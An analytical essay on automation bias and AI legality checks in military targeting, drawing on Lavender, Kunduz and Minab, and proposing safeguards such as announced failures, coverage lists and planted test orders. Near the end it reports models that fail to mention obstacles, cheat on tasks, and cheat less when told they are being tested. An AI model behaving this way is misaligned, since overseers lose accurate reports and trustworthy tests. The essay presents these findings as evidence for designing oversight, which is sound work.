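Knowledge of AI also seems to matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the same nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. An officer who has taken one short course on a new system could be in the group most vulnerable to automation bias.

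Reports from the war in Gaza suggest far more deference than the experiments do. An Israeli system called Lavender rated how likely individual Palestinians were to be militants. It marked about 37,000 people in the early weeks, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call that CIGI's *AI at War* summarises. Officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, even though the system was reportedly wrong about 10% of the time. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes one source who called the staff a "rubber stamp" and said they used those seconds to check the target was male.

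Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect, and point instead to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. NZ Herald describes a slower procedure, in which an analyst vetted the AI's recommendations and a senior officer then added them to a bank of targets. The original reports also say that the army did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence. If so, an officer who skipped this check was following policy, which is different from automation bias, though the effect on the person misidentified is the same.

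Older air defence incidents also include errors by both crews and systems. In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats.

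All of this evidence concerns advice or identifications that a machine gave, whereas the argument about legality checks concerns what officers infer when a machine gives no warning. Distrust has different effects in the two cases. An officer who distrusts an AI that recommends a strike will hesitate, which protects civilians. With a legality check, the officer already has a plan. Distrust of the software would make its warnings easier to dismiss, but if it gives none, the officer has nothing to distrust and the plan goes ahead. Distrust of warnings can coexist with trust in their absence, since many doctors override most alerts and still feel reassured when none appears.

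Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure omission errors, because participants never had a chance to correct a mistake without first receiving advice. The Israeli experiments did not measure them either, because they compared two sources of information about a proposed strike. To test the claim about commanders, researchers would have to give officers strike plans with a discoverable legal flaw, and compare how many find it with no software and with software that has missed it. In a very similar test with prescriptions, medical students missed far more dangers when the software was on, which makes the claim plausible. But officers may take a decision to kill more seriously than a student takes an invented prescription, and the Israeli results suggest that high stakes do make officers more careful.

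### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. The US investigation counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later counted 42. The intended target was a building about 400 metres away that Afghan forces believed insurgents were using. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the US military four days earlier, and staff had entered them correctly in the no-strike list, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East and Afghanistan.

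The aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops in an emergency. The crew therefore left without the normal briefing or the no-strike data, according to *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) by General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan at the time. A Pentagon training document, *Lessons Learned Vignette*, says that leaving with so little was "not unusual", because more information would follow electronically during the flight. Then the aircraft's satellite link failed. Someone emailed the no-strike data to the aircraft, but the email never arrived and the sender did not follow up, as Burns (2016) reports in *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic*.

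The crew also believed that someone had fired a missile at them, and they moved about eight miles away. At that distance the correct coordinates pointed their sensors at an open field, so they looked for the nearest large building matching the description they had received by radio and found the hospital. When they returned to their usual orbit, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again and found the real target, but he did not convince his colleagues, according to The Washington Times (2016). The crew asked the controller on the ground more than once to confirm the target, and he did, but they didn't know that he could see neither building.

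One minute before firing, the crew radioed their headquarters at Bagram and gave the hospital's coordinates as the target. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Aircrew | A view of the hospital and the correct coordinates of the intended target | The no-strike list |
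| Controller and commander on the ground | The correct coordinates of the intended target | A view of either building, and knowledge that the hospital existed |
| Headquarters at Bagram | The no-strike list and the coordinates the crew was about to attack | Video from the aircraft, and a system that compared the two |

At Kunduz, as on Air France 447, the protection was missing just when people needed it. The crew were partly aware of the lapse, because they knew they had missed the briefing and lost their link, but they had no indication that the missing information included a hospital.

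The incident is weaker evidence about reliance. No AI was involved, and the investigation did not find that anyone fired because they expected the list or the headquarters to stop them. The closest example of reliance is the crews' habit of taking off with minimal information, since they had learned to expect that the rest would arrive.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Palantir's Maven software helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, based on US officials, that attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to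 Outlook India.

In some of the reported failures, people bypassed warnings that were apparently visible. They might also have bypassed a legality check that only warned, as happens with most soft dose limits in a neonatal ward. In another reported failure, an analyst's note sat in a tool that was not connected to the others. A check that could read only the targeting system's own records would have missed the note and not flagged the strike. Outdated intelligence creates the same problem, because software that relies on an old description of a building will approve a strike if the building's former use made it a lawful target.

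Nobody outside the government can yet say which of these failures mattered most. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the attack broke the law of armed conflict, but could draw only on public evidence. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell from the Minab strike whether any officer took an absence of software warnings as clearance.

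### Obstacles that AI models leave out

A conventional program that cannot open the no-strike list will usually stop or show an error. A language model can write a fluent legal assessment without the list, and the commander won't know the list was missing unless the output includes a warning.

Developers have not fully solved the problem of AI models failing to report what they could not do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. The tests did not involve military law, and a legality check would have its own instructions and safeguards. Still,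 they show that a model can improve in one respect and become less likely to report what it could not do.

There is also no sensor for legality like the vane that measures an aircraft's angle of attack. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no instrument measures either quantity. Software can do well where the law depends only on facts in a database, such as whether a set of coordinates belongs to a hospital. But its designers can check its judgments of proportionality only against those of lawyers, who sometimes disagree. The coverage of such legal checks would probably be as uneven as that of prescribing software, and much harder to measure.

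### Will the other reviewers relax?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Engineers add spare parts because a back-up does not make the original part work less well, but people slacken if each assumes that someone else will deal with a problem, which Sagan called social shirking. He also warned that back-ups can share a hidden weakness, and that organisations may take greater risks because they feel better protected.

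He explains how shirking could happen but does not measure how often it does. In a well-documented case that fits his argument, two US fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed that he could see two aircraft, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation. The crew of a US radar aircraft, whose job included keeping track of friendly flights, did not intervene. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organisational scholar Scott Snook concluded that each of them had left part of the job to someone else.

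The confirmations at Kunduz were similar. The crew asked the controller, who relied on a description from Afghan troops. The ground commander, who had not seen the building, authorised the strike, and the headquarters acknowledged the call. Of the four parties to the decision, only the headquarters had both the coordinates and the list that would have exposed the mistake.

A legality check would add another participant of this kind. If the lawyer and the software both read the same target file, neither will catch an error in it, however diligent the lawyer is. If the lawyer also assumes that the software has checked the no-strike list, and the commander assumes that the lawyer has checked the software, a target may receive three approvals but only one real examination.

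The pace of targeting adds to the pressure. If ten lawyers working 12 hours each had to review 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about seven minutes for each. Militaries prepare many of the targets for the first day of a war well in advance, so the reviews before the strikes on Iran may have been much longer. Preparation helps less once the war is under way and the targets are new. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. A lawyer with that many files has a strong incentive to concentrate on those the software has flagged.

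There is little evidence that militaries would cut lawyers because of a legality check. But AI has allowed them to shrink other teams. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US leaders have also reduced the role of military lawyers for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and the Pentagon approved the loan of up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. These decisions show that legal staff are not safe from cuts, and a check that appeared to do their work would give leaders another argument for cutting them.

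The software could also have the opposite effect. If it reliably handled routine questions, lawyers could spend their seven minutes on whether the intelligence was current and whether the expected harm was excessive. That depends on whether commanders use the time saved to examine each strike more closely or to approve more strikes.

Shereshevsky's main concern is the number of strikes. He and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have never attacked every target the law allows, partly because they could not find them all, and that AI removes this constraint. A legality check could have a similar effect on individual decisions. A commander who would once have stayed well within the legal limit might plan right up to it, expecting the software to flag the plan if it went too far, as the captain at Habsheim planned a pass at the edge of a stall. This would be risk compensation, and it could kill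 many more civilians even if every order were lawful. Shereshevsky stresses that his own argument is theoretical, and extending it to legality checks is more speculative.

### What the commander still has to answer for

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, not software. The same principle applies in the Israeli military, where only a commander can make the final decision to use force, according to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*.

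The harder question is how far a commander may rely on software to meet the duty. Commanders already depend on intelligence officers, lawyers and sensors whose work they cannot repeat, and the law judges them on the information reasonably available at the time. One view is that relying on a well-tested AI check is no different, and that a commander who ignored an available one might even be failing to take a feasible precaution. Critics reply that commanders often cannot question an AI system about how it reached its advice, as they can a lawyer. Some scholars cited by Kahn and colleagues, including Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, warn that officers who work with such systems could become passive recipients of the systems' output rather than active decision-makers.

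Both sides can accept that the answer depends on what the commander knew. A commander who orders a strike without opening a file that shows children at the site has probably not done everything feasible, whatever the software reported. But when an automated check loses its connection to the no-strike list without any notice, the commander's reliance on it may be reasonable. The commander still has the duty in that case but may not be to blame, and it may be impossible to convict anyone.

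After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military did not accept equipment failure as a complete excuse. CENTCOM (2016) states that some personnel failed to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Investigators found that the commanders on the ground and in the air should have known that the building was a hospital, according to Burns. But CENTCOM did not consider the failures a war crime, because nobody had intentionally attacked a hospital. Sixteen people faced possible discipline, but none faced a court martial. MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, disputed that a grave breach of the law requires intent.

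Commanders remain responsible for the legality of their orders, but it is much less certain that they will be punished when an AI check misses an unlawful one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Commanders have a reason to keep examining orders themselves if they expect to answer personally for what a check misses, and a reason to stop if they expect a record of "no objection" to protect them.

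### Why a check could still be worth having

A legality check could prevent many more unlawful strikes than it caused, even if commanders and lawyers came to rely on it. The break-even arithmetic for pumps applies here too. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 proposed strikes are unlawful because of a mistake, and that reviewers now catch 60% of them, so eight go ahead. A military then installs a check that catches 70% of unlawful strikes but detects nothing 5% of the time. The reviewers relax so much that they catch only 30%.

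| Arrangement | Unlawful strikes that go ahead, per 1,000 proposed |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone, as careful as now | 8 |
| Check added, reviewers as careful as now | 2.7 |
| Check added, reviewers half as effective | 4.7 |
| Check alone, all reviewers gone | 6.7 |
| Reviewers half as effective, check blind | 14 |

The last row shows the real danger that the four claims describe. But with these figures, the check would have to be blind about 39% of the time before the relaxed reviewers and the software together did worse than the reviewers do now. Anyone who opposes a check because people will rely on it has to show that its coverage would be much lower than assumed here, that it would often be blind, or that it would fail mainly on the worst strikes.

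Any of those could be true. If the check caught only 10% of mistakes that come from outdated intelligence, and reviewers became less careful about those too, nearly 13 such mistakes would get through for every eight that do now. The number of strikes also matters. If a military used the time saved to carry out twice as many, it would commit slightly more unlawful strikes in total than before, even though each one was less likely to be unlawful.

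AI could also give people better information on which to base their judgments. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, consider software that would analyse a camera feed and quickly draw a soldier's attention to weapons or military vehicles. The crew over Kunduz watched people walk around the hospital for more than an hour and saw nobody who appeared to be armed.

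Kunduz is also the best example of what a simple check could do. A minute before the first shot, the headquarters at Bagram had the hospital's coordinates from the crew and the same coordinates on the no-strike list. It had no program to compare the two, though one could have done so in well under a second. The staff might still have overridden a warning, because they were tired, had no video, and believed that troops on the ground needed immediate help.

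## Measures against misplaced reliance

At Kunduz, a program that compared coordinates would have helped only if it was running with the current list and someone at headquarters acted on its warning. Regular tests and counts of alerts, which have already exposed dead protections in aircraft and hospitals, can show whether such a program is running. Designers and commanders could add six further measures, for which the evidence varies a good deal:

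| Measure | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Announce the loss, then block the action or hand it to a person | Accidents and outages show the harm of silence; the choice between blocking and handing over rests on reasoning |
| Show coverage with every result | Reasoning, with some related experiments |
| Let operators meet failures in training | Laboratory studies of students |
| Have people judge before they see the machine's answer | Experiments in which professionals judged past or written cases |
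| Practise without the protection | Simulator tests of working pilots, and a laboratory experiment |
| Plant known bad cases | Airports use it widely, but the evidence that it improves detection comes from the laboratory |

### Announcing the loss

If a protection displays only problems, an operator cannot tell whether it has found none or has stopped working. A legality check could instead issue a dated clearance for every order it passes. If the check stopped working, orders would have no clearance, and an officer could notice this on a single order without keeping count of alerts. A conventional program should issue the clearance, and only after confirming that the no-strike list and the target file had opened, because a language model can write a convincing assessment without either.

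The designer has to decide what happens to an order that arrives while the check is down. The system can block it until the check is working again, or pass it to a person with a notice that it has not been checked. In the earlier example, 20 of every 1,000 proposed strikes are unlawful and the check fails 5% of the time, so 50 strikes arrive during a lapse and one of them is unlawful. If the lapse is silent and relaxed reviewers catch only 30% of unlawful strikes, an average of 0.7 go ahead. If a notice brings reviewers back to their earlier 60%, the average falls to 0.4. Blocking stops every unlawful strike but also delays 49 lawful ones, or about 120 for each unlawful strike that would go ahead under a fully effective notice.

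That delay does little harm when planners have chosen the target weeks ahead. When troops are under fire, it could get people killed, so a military would probably want to hand over emergency strikes instead of blocking them. But Kunduz was an emergency strike, and the haste that justified skipping the usual steps also made a mistake more likely. One compromise is to let an emergency order proceed only after a second person has compared its coordinates with a separate copy of the list. Blocking also tempts people to bypass the system, as nurses do when they program a pump outside its drug library.

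A notice that only expresses doubt is not enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. They could still see the advice, so a legality check should show no verdict at all during a lapse. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* similarly recommends that medical software openly decline to judge unsupported inputs and give the doctor a route to expert review.

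The notice that a check was down also needs to stay with the order, so that whoever carries out the order can see it. The nurse in San Francisco did not know that two colleagues had dismissed warnings about the dose. Without the notice, a pilot who receives a target from headquarters would likewise not know that the check was down when someone approved the target.

### Showing what the check examined

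A clearance can still mislead if the officer doesn't know what it covers. The check could list the questions it examined, the data it used and the date of those data. For an invented strike on a warehouse, the list might look like this:

| Question | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Do the coordinates match the no-strike list? | No match | List from this morning |
| Is the building still in military use? | Not confirmed | Latest image 14 months old |
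| Would the harm to civilians be excessive? | Not assessed | None |

A display that showed only "no objection" would hide the second and third rows. The date shown has to be when the building was last observed, because someone may have saved the file this morning even though no one has looked at the building for a year. If outdated intelligence did contribute to the strike on the school in Minab, such a list should expose this kind of gap.

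*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance on AI into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. A coverage list belongs partly to both groups, because it gives the lawyer something specific to look up. Related remedies have had disappointing results. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which clinicians became less accurate after seeing the output of a systematically biased model, and explanations of that output did not fully correct this.

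An explanation supports an answer that the software has given, whereas a coverage list identifies questions that it has left open. This difference gives some reason to expect the list to work better, but the studies of explanations do not test it. The main practical danger is that officers who see the same rows on 50 files a day will stop reading them, much as neonatal staff came to override most soft limits. To reduce this risk, the display could show only the gaps and require the officer to name the person who filled each one before the order proceeds.

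### Meeting failures in training

Instructors can tell operators that a protection sometimes fails, or they can let it fail during an exercise. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and recommended a repair. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. It worked perfectly throughout training for half of them, but missed two of the ten faults for the others, and the experimenter gave this second group feedback on how well they had detected faults.

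In the test that followed, the aid caught nine faults in a row and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, about a fifth of each group missed it. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure what the second had learned in training, but in a cockpit or a targeting cell, that first failure could kill people.

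The lesson was narrow, however. At the end of the test, the aid recommended the wrong repair, and 74% of the students ordered it, with hardly any difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite pattern from a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention than others when the aid showed no fault. Checking did not always help either, since a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

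*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The 2008 result is compatible with that, since the training reduced missed faults without eliminating them, though the reduction was large for two staged failures. The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last a month. Each group also had only about a dozen people.

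Because the lesson was so specific, officers would need to practice with each kind of failure separately. In one exercise, the check could lose access to the no-strike list without warning. In another, it could approve a strike based on an old description of the building. The trainee captain on the Asiana flight, by contrast, had been shown in a simulator how the autothrottle would save the aircraft, but the demonstration left out the exception.

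This training takes instructors' time, and it can also lead officers to distrust valid objections if they have seen the check produce several unfounded ones. If the main worry is that officers take the absence of an objection as a sign of safety, the exercises should mostly contain dangers that the check misses.

### Judging before seeing the answer

People who record their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer cannot use that answer in place of making one. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strongly the machine's answer can influence people. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% for inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% for the most experienced.

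In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's estimates together with the image. To reduce misplaced reliance, others had to record their own diagnoses before seeing the estimates, and could then revise them. Those who judged first rarely changed their minds and agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer overall. Worryingly, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

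The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it meant losing some accuracy. Radiologists who saw its estimates from the start did marginally better. But the estimates had little influence even on these radiologists when a finding could threaten the animal's life. This is a modest reason to hope that professionals rely less on software when the stakes are high.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US doctors assessed written cases based on real patients. Doctors with ordinary reference sources scored 75% on average. Those who judged first and then consulted a customised version of GPT-4 scored 82%, and those who could consult it from the start scored 85%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9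 percentage points higher. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

GPT-4 is an old model. Ignoring a better model's advice would lead to more mistakes, which weakens the case for having people judge before they see the advice as a way to get the right answer today. Judging first still helps people stay able to reach the right answer without the model.

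Everett and colleagues also noticed that the doctors and the AI influenced each other. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had not. If a military wants two independent opinions on a strike, it must also hide the lawyer's view from the software until the software has finished its analysis.

These experiments tested responses to advice. Judging first should help more when a legality check is silent, because the officer has to look for problems before learning that the check found none. But the officer knows the check comes next and may look only briefly. Even after a serious first judgement, the check may change how certain the officer feels. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output.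 When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

Hiding the machine's answer takes some care. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a field study in which the AI's verdict was already visible in the list of examinations. Some radiologists read the examinations marked "normal" together, then switched to other software for the rest. They did this largely for convenience, but a lawyer who could see the check's verdicts in a list of files could sort the work in the same way, and would then no longer judge each file before seeing the verdict.

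The main drawback is the time required. In the earlier example, ten lawyers working 12 hours each had 7,200 minutes for 1,000 targets. Giving one target in ten an independent 20-minute review would take 2,000 minutes and leave just under six for each of the others. If the military chose the reviewed targets at random, it could estimate how many legal flaws its lawyers find unaided, and whether that number is falling. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping similar records in medicine: the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital could then see how often the software leads a doctor to change a right answer to a wrong one.

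### Practising without the protection

Regular practice without a protection is meant to preserve the skills that people need during a lapse. Recent practice helped the airline pilots in the simulator tests fly by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of the flight. A lawyer should therefore practise finding the facts that make a strike unlawful, as well as writing the opinion.

Practice at doing a task by hand may also make people better at supervising the automation when it returns. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people supervise automated gauges while doing two other tasks. Partway through, some participants monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. Once the automation was back, they caught more of its failures than people who had used it throughout. Simple practice does not cure complacency, but in this experiment people briefly did the automation's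 job themselves. The benefit appeared within the same experiment and may not last from one month to the next.

Switching off a protection during real work can hurt people. Suppose a hospital turned off its prescribing software for a day on which doctors placed 1,000 orders, ten of them dangerous. At the rates from the prescribing experiment, doctors would miss 4.9 of the ten, compared with 3.2 with average software. The hospital could give doctors much of the same practice without that risk by running the software in the background and showing its alerts after the doctor signed an order but before it reached the pharmacy.

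Lawyers could practise on old strike files with known flaws, at the pace of a real campaign and with the automated check off. Some sessions should be unannounced, because pilots handled familiar emergencies less well when they did not expect them. If lawyers found fewer flaws than they had before the check was introduced, they would need to practise more often. A military that adopts this measure also has to keep enough lawyers to do the work by hand, which may be the measure's largest cost.

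### Planting known bad cases

Airport screeners look at X-rays of thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Regulators in many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). A screener who spots the false threat learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take more training.

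Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and many attempts to correct this have failed, including making people wait before they answer. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one in ten real displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays, either spread among the 250 real ones or grouped in a block, raised the share of real Ts students found without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students, that share rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

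The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O but the planted targets were all the same letter, they got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. If the same is true of baggage, false guns will not help screeners find bombs that look nothing like guns. In the blocks that included planted targets, students looking for both letters saw a planted target in one of every four displays, far more often than a hospital or headquarters could tolerate. Becker and colleagues suggest that the airport system may directly improve detection, but they did not measure detection at airports.

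Planted orders could test both a legality check and the people around it. Suppose that a healthy check catches 95% of unlawful orders. Each week, testers send it ten planted ones and raise an alarm if it misses two or more. A healthy check has a 59.9% chance of missing none (0.95^10) and a 31.5% chance of missing exactly one (10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9), so the alarm sounds in about 9% of weeks. If the catch rate has fallen to 70%, those chances are 2.8% and 12.1%, and the alarm sounds in about 85% of weeks.

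| Planted orders | Misses that raise the alarm | Chance of an alarm, healthy check | Chance of an alarm, catch rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or more | 9% | 85% |
| 10 | 3 or more | 1% | 62% |
| 20 | 4 or more | 2% | 89% |

If testers send ten orders a week, a healthy check would cause four or five false alarms a year. Suppose the check is degraded in one week out of 20. The probability that it is degraded is then about a third after one alarm, and about 84% if testers immediately send another ten orders and the alarm sounds again. It would be sensible to warn reviewers after the first alarm and take the check out of service only after the second.

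Ten orders are enough to detect a large failure. A check that had stopped working entirely would set off the alarm after the first two orders. But if the catch rate fell from 95% to 90%, which would double the number of unlawful orders that got through, the alarm would sound only 26% of the time.

### Objections to planted orders

A planted order must look real but never reach a weapon, and the more convincing it is, the more harm it could do if someone acted on it. Kunduz shows why a plan that depends on an email or a colleague's memory would not be safe enough. Weapons could require a release code that planted orders never receive, so that a planted order would have no effect even if nobody caught it.

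People may also start to treat real orders as tests. If 20 of every 1,000 real orders are unlawful and testers add ten more, a third of the unlawful orders that officers see are planted. An officer who receives a shocking order might assume it is a test, much as the nurse in San Francisco wondered whether a bizarre dose belonged to a research programme. Officers would have to object to every such order as if it were real and learn only afterwards whether it was.

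Planted orders also reveal only the failures that someone thought of. A test patient with the old drug code would not have exposed the fault in Boston's thyroid alert, and ten planted strikes on listed hospitals would not show that a check had stopped detecting outdated intelligence. Testers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by basing orders on real mistakes and near misses and asking outsiders to write some of them.

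A newer problem is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's November system card for the two models, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Awareness alone does not prove that a model acts differently. A blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gives more direct evidence from a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and it did not involve military law.

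If a legality check behaved this way, it might catch 95% of planted orders but a much smaller share of real ones, and planting more orders would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Testers can make planted orders harder to recognize by taking a real past order, changing one fact and sending it through the usual channel. They can also use a conventional program to compare orders with the no-strike list, because it processes planted and real orders the same way.

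The remaining option is to test the check on real orders by having lawyers review a random sample of those it has passed. This avoids the problem of recognition, but it is slow. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 orders are unlawful. Lawyers who reviewed 500 passed orders without error would find about three unlawful ones if the catch rate had fallen to 70%, and at most one if the check was working properly. At seven minutes an order, they would need 58 hours to learn roughly what they could learn from ten planted orders in an afternoon.
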